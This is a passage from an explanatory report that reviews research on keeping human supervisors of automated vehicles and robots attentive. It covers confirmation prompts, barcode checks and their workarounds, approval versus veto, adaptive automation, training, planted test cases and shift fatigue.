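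Other research found clearer signs that people get used to warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), a field study by Ancker and colleagues, found that primary care clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. But their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time, which fits with the lasting effect in the emergency departments.

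For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, but dropped less when the warning changed its appearance. The scans do not show how many people would have ignored a real threat, since a familiar picture may simply take less effort to recognise.

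The hospital results suggest that a prompt can keep working if it makes people pause and asks about something specific. A company that adds the same prompt to every command should expect less benefit, because most of the prompts will be pointless and operators will quickly learn this.

### Barcode scans and workarounds

A machine cross-check does not depend on the operator reading anything. In many hospitals, nurses scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine, and software compares both with the doctor's order.

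*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon and colleagues, 2010) reports a field study at one hospital. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units with and without the bar-code system. Excluding timing errors, the error rate was 11.5 percent without the system and 6.8 percent with it. The rate of potentially harmful non-timing errors fell from 3.1 to 1.6 percent, and errors in copying out orders fell from 6.1 percent to none. The hospital introduced electronic medication records along with the scanners, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to scanning.

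Young, Slebodnik and Sands concluded more cautiously in their 2010 review, *Bar code technology and medication administration error*, that barcodes had not clearly reduced medication errors but had revealed errors that the usual methods missed. A hospital that counts only the errors it discovers could therefore record a higher error rate after it introduces scanning. Poon and colleagues avoided this problem by having observers watch nurses work with and without the scanners.

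Warehouse companies use similar scans when people pick goods from shelves but have published little comparable data. Hospital pharmacies do similar work when they fill orders from stock. *Study shows efficacy of bar code usage* describes a field study of three ways to use barcodes in a pharmacy. When staff had to scan every dose, the errors the system was meant to catch fell by 93 to 96 percent. When they did not have to scan every dose, these errors fell by only 60 percent, and potentially harmful ones became 2.4 times as common. A warehouse that scans one item from each batch might have the same problem if the batch contains a stray item.

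A rule to scan everything works only if people follow it. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) identified 15 kinds of workaround at five hospitals, using observation, interviews and computer logs from 2003 to 2006. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, carts and their belt rings, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Some scanned one package several times instead of scanning each one. Others left the computer cart in the corridor because it did not fit into the room, so they could not see any warning that they had the wrong patient.

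Staff used many of these workarounds to get past real obstacles. Labels tore, batteries ran out, wireless connections failed, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Nurses did not want to wake a sleeping patient to scan a wrist. In one month's logs from four of the hospitals, staff overrode the system for 10.3 percent of the medicines they recorded. Most of these overrides may have been harmless, since a nurse can give the right medicine without scanning it, but the scan could not have caught any errors that did occur.

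Newer systems have not ended the difficulties with barcode checks. *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2021) cites an observational study from that year in which they were still widespread. However, *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two similar surgical wards in a British hospital and found that drug rounds seemed to take no longer on the ward with scanners, where nurses also identified patients more often.

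A robot company could require a worker to scan the code on a stopped robot before the control room can restart it. This would keep the control room from restarting the wrong robot, provided the worker scans the code on the machine and not a copy taped to a clipboard. The scan would not show whether someone else is still reaching under the forks. The company should also count how often people override the check, because frequent overrides may mean that the labels or scanners work poorly.

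Adding a machine check can also lead people to drop an existing check. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, a study based on group interviews, pharmacists at a children's hospital said that scanning saved time partly because it replaced a colleague's check of the medicine. This is reasonable if the colleague only compared labels, but if the colleague also sometimes noticed that a dose made no sense for the child, the hospital has lost a check that the scanner cannot replace.

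### Approval and veto

An operator's approval of a robot's proposal is itself a confirmation step. Researchers call approval management by consent and veto management by exception.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared approval and veto with manual control in a laboratory study, *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). Twelve people each controlled one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95 percent of the time for others. Approval gave some clear performance advantages over veto and manual control. However, participants controlled at most four drones, so they did not face the long queue of proposals that an operator of 40 robots might have.

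People can approve an action without understanding it. In the flight-simulator study *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others, the aircraft's automation was about to carry out the instruction inappropriately.

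The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially when they had little time. They did particularly badly when the problem lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction. To catch this, a pilot has to work out what the automation will do next and compare that with what the controller wanted. Fleet operators have the same difficulty if they must approve "continue to 8 Elm Road" without seeing the route, which may cross a trench even if the destination is right.

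Olson and Sarter did not test a veto, so their results do not contradict those of Ruff and colleagues. Whether a veto or required approval catches more errors depends on how carefully operators check under each. If operators with a veto look at 60 percent of proposals in time and catch 80 percent of the bad ones they look at, they stop 48 percent of all bad proposals. Operators who must approve every proposal do better only if they catch more than 48 percent of the bad ones.

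### Deciding before seeing the advice

Operators might check a proposal more carefully if they had to form their own opinion first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

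The researchers tried three ways to make people think. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. Others had to click a button to see the advice, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups saw the advice and an explanation at once, in some cases with the system's stated confidence. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient.

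| Measure | No AI | Advice at once | Made to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answers overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice but did not improve results overall. Even with them, people did much worse on the meals with wrong advice than those who had no advice at all. The researchers found no significant differences between the three designs, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait, or that it works by itself. (Buçinca and colleagues do cite earlier research in which people decided better if they saw the advice only after making their own decision.)

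Judging from the averages, right answers on the meals with good advice fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent, which would explain the lack of overall gain. In a fleet whose proposals are nearly always right, the same changes would lower overall accuracy. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, they would add about 2 right answers among those 10 and lose about 50 among the other 990. The changes could still be worthwhile if the 2 prevented errors might have injured someone and the 50 added errors would only cause delays.

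Participants also found the designs more complex than getting the advice immediately, and they tended to do worst on wrong advice with the systems they liked and trusted most. The benefit depended on the person. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right despite wrong advice rose from 2 to 11 percent. Among the others, it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance.

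An operator who has to decide before seeing the proposal also loses the time it was supposed to save. A company could therefore reserve this step for a few risky situations. At a row of cones, for instance, the interface could require the operator to mark the closed lane before showing the robotaxi's proposed path.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose operators send 1,000 commands and 2 percent of them, or 20, are wrong. If a second check catches 90 percent of the errors, 2 remain and the error rate falls to 0.2 percent. But if the checker often misreads the scene the same way the operator did, the check might catch only 30 percent, leaving 14 errors and a rate of 1.4 percent.

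The share of errors that a second person catches would drop from 90 to 30 percent if two thirds of the errors came from pictures that misled everyone who saw them, and the second person caught 90 percent of the rest. Blurred video, a badly placed camera or an ambiguous question could mislead everyone.

Shared misreading also raises the number of checks needed to catch one error, from about 56 in the better case to about 167 in the worse one. If a check takes a colleague 30 seconds, the work per error caught rises from 28 minutes to 83.

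The second person will also object to some correct commands. If they reject 2 percent of the 980 correct ones, they raise about 20 false objections, compared with 6 to 18 justified ones. The company needs a way to settle these disagreements, and it should not assume that the second person is right.

To keep the checks independent, the colleague should answer without seeing the first answer, unlike the pairs in Skitka's experiments. The colleague also has to do the check properly. In hospitals that required a second nurse to confirm high-risk medicines, Koppel and colleagues found that some nurses confirmed them without reviewing them. A different camera angle may help more than a second person checking the same picture.

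### Question wording and unequal costs

A confirmation step cannot fix a badly worded question. The agent in the Austin school bus case answered "No" to a question with two parts, and a second agent could have misread it the same way. Two separate questions would be clearer: "Is this a school bus?" and "Are its red lights flashing or its stop arms out?" The buttons could also name the consequence, such as "stay stopped" and "drive past", so an agent who presses the wrong one is more likely to notice.

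A yes-or-no question also forces an agent who cannot see the lights clearly to guess. An "unsure" button would let the agent say so, and the car could then stay where it is and request another opinion. Agents might press the button too often to avoid blame, or too rarely if the company measures how fast they settle requests. The company would have to track how often they use it and check whether those scenes were unclear.

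If an operator wrongly says that a stopped bus's signals are active, the passenger is delayed by perhaps a minute, but if the operator wrongly says they are inactive, the car drives past children who may be about to cross.

If signals are active in 80 percent of cases and agents are right 98 percent of the time, as before, then agents answering 1,000 such questions give 212 "no" answers, of which 16 are wrong, and only 4 wrong "yes" answers. If the company asks a second agent only after a "no", that agent checks all 16 dangerous errors by reviewing 212 answers instead of 1,000.

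If a second agent judges the scene independently and also answers "no", the chance that the signals are active falls from 7.5 percent to about 0.17 percent. If both agents tend to misread the scene in the same way, so that the second corrects only 30 percent of the first's wrong answers, the chance is still about 5.5 percent.

How low the chance of a wrong command must be depends on the harm it would do. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should move only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about 0.1 percent. Even checks by two independent agents do not quite get the chance that low, so the car should keep waiting until its own sensors show that the bus has turned off its signals or left.

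The answer that sets a vehicle moving usually needs the stricter check, but a robot stopped on a railway crossing is in more danger if it stays than if it moves. In that case, the company could let the robot clear the tracks unless an operator objects, and require a second person to confirm any order to stay.

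## Can task sharing, training and feedback keep supervisors attentive?

A confirmation step protects one command, but an operator also has to stay attentive during the hours between commands. Companies can try to help by changing how operators and machines divide the work, training operators on failures, or showing them their own errors.

### More automation and harder falls

If people cope worse with failures when a machine does more of their work, giving some of it back should help. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested whether people do cope worse. It pooled 18 experiments, nearly all in laboratories, that each compared at least two amounts of automation. The researchers divided work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given step or also took over a later one.

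For each experiment, they ranked the versions by amount of automation and by results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (0.51, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

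The loss after a breakdown looked much larger (−0.90) in experiments that compared aids that only supply or analyse information with aids that choose an action. The researchers concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where failures are a serious concern. However, only two of the six experiments of this kind had measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's own group. The battlefield and air-defence experiments described earlier provide some further support, since wrong recommendations did more harm there than wrong information.

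The rankings show whether a difference was statistically significant but not how large it was, so we can't use them to estimate how many more failures an operator would miss if the software also chose the robots' routes. The meta-analysis found no level of automation that gave the benefit without the drawback, which is evidence against the common advice to aim for a medium level.

### The dispute over realistic control rooms

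Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. Crews ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, by hand or with one of three levels of automation, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. With more automation, crews had better situation awareness and handled the failure no worse. Their workload did not fall, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it would.

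The same year, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the valve failed while the computer support kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the support itself. The situation awareness questionnaire asked which plant readings were important, so an operator could score well without knowing the current readings. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it might have missed a real difference. Finally, the operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch with the process when it was more automated.

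Jamieson and Skraaning answered these objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so nobody can predict performance in complex systems from experiments on simple tasks.

The first objection is strong, and the two situations it distinguishes both occur in fleets. If a delivery robot's wheel jams while the planning software works normally, software that diagnoses the fault and proposes a remedy may well help the operator, since similar software seems to have done no harm in the nuclear simulator. If the planning software itself proposes a route across a trench, we can learn little from the nuclear experiment. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that results from students don't automatically apply to trained crews, and Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is still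 open for real workplaces.

Automation doesn't always improve even routine performance. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a US Air Force simulation in which people planned routes for one or three drones. Participants took longer with high automation because they spent time checking an aid they knew could be wrong.

### Returning a task for ten minutes

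Adaptive automation changes how work is divided between the person and the machine as the work goes on. One version periodically gives a task back to the person so that they stay familiar with it.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the same kind of simulated flight as the 1993 complacency experiment. The experiment had three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second, everyone in one group had to watch the engine gauges themselves for 10 minutes before the automated routine took over again. In another group, only people who had monitored poorly had to do this. For the remaining participants, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

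Every group detected few of the routine's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that were given the task back for 10 minutes of manual work detected significantly more failures afterwards.

The manual period may have helped because participants had to deal with every engine malfunction, including the many that the routine would have corrected. If that is the reason, other ways of showing operators more problems might also work. The experiment followed people for no more than 40 minutes after the manual period, so it doesn't show how often an operator would need one. A ten-minute manual period every hour would take up two hours of a 12-hour shift.

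Which task the operator gets back also matters. A remote assistant can't drive the car, but the company could hide the car's proposal for a few randomly chosen requests and have the assistant work out the answer alone. A drone supervisor could take over the checks on one drone for ten minutes, provided someone else watched the others.

### Adding help when the operator falls behind

A second version of adaptive automation adds help when the person is struggling. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested it in a laboratory simulation with one drone and one ground vehicle. Missions lasted about five minutes, and participants had six seconds to identify each target the drone found. They also restarted or rerouted the ground vehicle whenever it stopped, answered radio messages, and reported when a military unit's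 icon moved on the map.

People easily miss such movements. The researchers cite a 2004 laboratory study by Durlach in which detection of moved icons fell from 79 to 37 percent when another event on the screen, such as a window closing, distracted people at the same moment.

When software identified the drone's targets, participants noticed more changes on the map, had better situation awareness and reported less workload than when they did everything by hand. They noticed even more changes and reported even less workload when the software switched on only after they had been missing changes than when it ran the whole time.

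The system could measure what participants missed because the experimenters had programmed every movement of the icons. A fleet company has no such record of real problems that nobody noticed. Parasuraman and colleagues list other possible triggers, including critical events, physiological measurements and a model of the operator's workload. A surge in requests would be an easy trigger to use, but it shows only how much work has arrived, not how well the operator is coping.

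*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* defines the goal as keeping the operator's workload within a suitable range. Software should therefore hand work back when the operator has little to do, since underload can do as much harm as overload. This is consistent with the two laboratory results, though neither experiment tested a system that moved work in both directions.

### The cost of a changing division of work

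Every change in who does what is also an opportunity for a mode error. Ruff and Calhoun describe two further simulations in which people assigned imaging tasks to drones and then planned new routes for them. In the first, people completed both steps faster when the steps had similar levels of automation than when only one was highly automated. Similar levels again worked better in the second simulation, which had a heavier workload and also provided evidence of mode errors. Ruff and Calhoun warn that fine adjustments of automation during a mission could cancel out the benefit of the reduced workload.

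One remedy is to let the operator choose how much to delegate. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, propose an interface on which the operator can delegate anything from a whole search mission to a single step. They argue that if a system adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, its unpredictability may outweigh the benefits of the automation. Their paper presents a design and has no results. One weakness is that an overloaded operator may be too busy to ask for help or may not realise that they need it. The software could offer help for the operator to accept, but that adds another prompt at a busy moment.

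Sharing a single action may carry less risk of confusion. In another Air Force experiment, people switched from one drone's camera to another's. The screen either cut directly to the new picture or took several seconds to rise to a high overview and descend to it. The slower change helped people decide where to point the new camera. The results also suggested that the operator should steer the overview and choose when to descend, rather than leave the whole movement to the software.

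### Training that includes failures

Operators can also experience automation failures in training before they meet them at work. In the laboratory study *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might. The researchers then recorded which readings each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis and compared them with the readings needed to verify it.

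People who had seen failures in training were less complacent and checked more of the necessary readings, but they still did not check enough. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. Too few did so for the experiment to establish whether the training also prevented these commission errors.

This study has the advantage of measuring what people checked rather than inferring complacency from a missed failure. But the test came soon after the training, and a robot operator may go months between failures. The type of failure used in training may also matter, because practising with wrong diagnoses teaches people to verify a diagnosis, which does not help when the aid reports nothing. Similarly, in Skitka's experiment, explaining both types of error reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed but not the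 number of events they missed.

Trainers must also avoid giving a false impression of how often the machine fails. If 5 of 50 practice proposals are wrong, a trainee may expect 10 percent of real ones to be wrong and reject many good proposals. The trainer should state the real failure rate and when failures are most common.

### Planted test cases

Airport baggage screeners rarely see a real weapon or bomb, so they get almost no practice at finding one and little feedback on whether they would. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. If the screener reports it, the screen immediately shows that it was a test, and if they clear the bag, it shows what they missed.

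Laboratory research suggests why this could work. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped. Afterwards, people remained just as ready to report targets, even when targets were rare again and there was no feedback.

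The researchers concluded that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report them but no worse at telling them from other objects. Planted cases should therefore reduce misses but increase false alarms. This is worthwhile when a miss could kill someone and a false alarm means a second look at a bag.

A robot company could plant wrong proposals among the real ones as tests. Suppose one real proposal in 1,000 is wrong and the company adds 20 wrong ones for every 1,000. Operators would see about 21 wrong proposals in 1,020, or 2 percent instead of 0.1 percent, for about 2 percent more work. The software would have to keep answers to the tests from reaching real vehicles, and it should hold back tests whenever real requests are waiting.

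Immediate feedback on tests matters because an operator who wrongly approves a real path may never learn of the mistake if the robot gets through anyway. Being told right away that they failed a test can correct their impression of both the robot's proposals and their own checking.

Planted errors would also let the company measure how often supervisors miss errors, because it would know how many there were to catch. If a control room misses 60 of 500 planted errors, its miss rate is 12 percent, plus or minus about 3 percentage points. But 500 planted errors split among 70 agents is only about seven each, far too few to judge an individual.

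### Learning to spot the tests

All of this depends on operators treating the tests as real. They may spot a recorded scene because it shows sunshine on a rainy day, lacks the usual video delay, or comes from a car that isn't on the map. If the company has only a few tests, operators will start to recognise them, and immediate feedback speeds this up by revealing which cases were planted. Operators could then score almost perfectly on tests while missing as many real errors as before. They might even check less when they can tell a case is real.

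The company can look for signs that operators recognize planted test cases by comparing their results on old and new tests. If operators catch 95 percent of the errors in tests they have seen before and 75 percent in new ones, memory probably explains much of the difference, provided the two sets are equally hard. Operators may also be recognizing tests if they answer planted cases more slowly than real cases of similar difficulty. Recordings of the fleet's own past errors make good tests because they contain the details of real work, but each operator should see a given recording only once.

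Some planted test cases should also contain correct proposals that look suspicious, because if every test contains an error, an operator who suspects a test can pass by rejecting the proposal. If managers use failed tests mainly for punishment, operators have a strong reason to warn each other about the tests.

### Shifts, breaks and error reviews

The companies' 2026 letters to Senator Markey describe more conventional measures. Aurora's specialists work four 12-hour shifts one week and three the next, an average of 42 hours a week. According to Interiano, they get lunch and other breaks and must leave their workstations for each one. They also receive fatigue training, can take time off for fatigue, and can report it without retaliation.

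At May Mobility, operators fill in a questionnaire before every shift. According to the company's letter, it asks whether they are well rested and sober, and a site manager also judges whether each operator is fit to work that day.

Research on fatigue supports short shifts and frequent breaks more than 12-hour shifts. *Shift work, safety and productivity* (Folkard and Tucker, 2003) combined field studies of injuries and accidents, mostly in industry. The risk was about 27 percent higher on 12-hour shifts than on 8-hour shifts, and about 30 percent higher at night than in the morning. It also rose over successive nights, and was about 36 percent higher on the fourth than the first. Aurora's night staff may work four nights in a row.

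In another field study, *Rest breaks and accident risk* (2003), Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald examined injuries at a car factory where people worked two hours between breaks. Injuries were about twice as frequent in the last half-hour before a break as in the first half-hour after one. May Mobility's schedule of a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work fits this evidence well.

A remote assistant's errors may follow a different pattern from factory injuries. Twelve-hour shifts also require two handovers a day instead of three and leave more days free for rest, but we can't assume that these advantages offset the extra fatigue.

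Self-reports are a weak safeguard, too. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Van Dongen and colleagues restricted some of their 48 participants to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks in a laboratory. Their performance kept getting worse, but their reported sleepiness rose only slightly after the first few days. A sleep-deprived operator could therefore honestly tell May Mobility that they were well rested. The manager's assessment might catch some such operators, though a tired person can seem alert during a short conversation.

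Aurora also limits personal devices, irrelevant conversation and other distractions in what it calls a "sanitized" workspace. The operator's phone use in the Tempe crash shows why. The evidence for such limits is less clear in quiet control rooms. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), by Cummings and colleagues, reports a four-hour laboratory simulation in which participants had very little to do and were distracted almost half the time. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, and the second-best switched regularly between the task and other things. Removing phones prevents one kind of distraction, but it doesn't give a bored operator anything else to pay attention to.

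When a specialist makes an error, Aurora investigates how it happened and may change its tools or procedures, which seems better than just blaming the specialist. It records every session under the specialist's user ID and requires a safety analysis if a truck crashes during a session. The recordings could supply realistic test cases. Aurora doesn't say in its letter whether or how soon specialists find out that an answer was wrong.

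Aurora and May Mobility state these policies but give no figures showing that they reduce errors. The companies could use planted cases to test whether they do. If remote assistants' errors rose with shift length as industrial injuries do, a miss rate of 10 percent on 8-hour shifts would become 12.7 percent on 12-hour shifts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, a company would need about 2,200 planted cases for each shift length.
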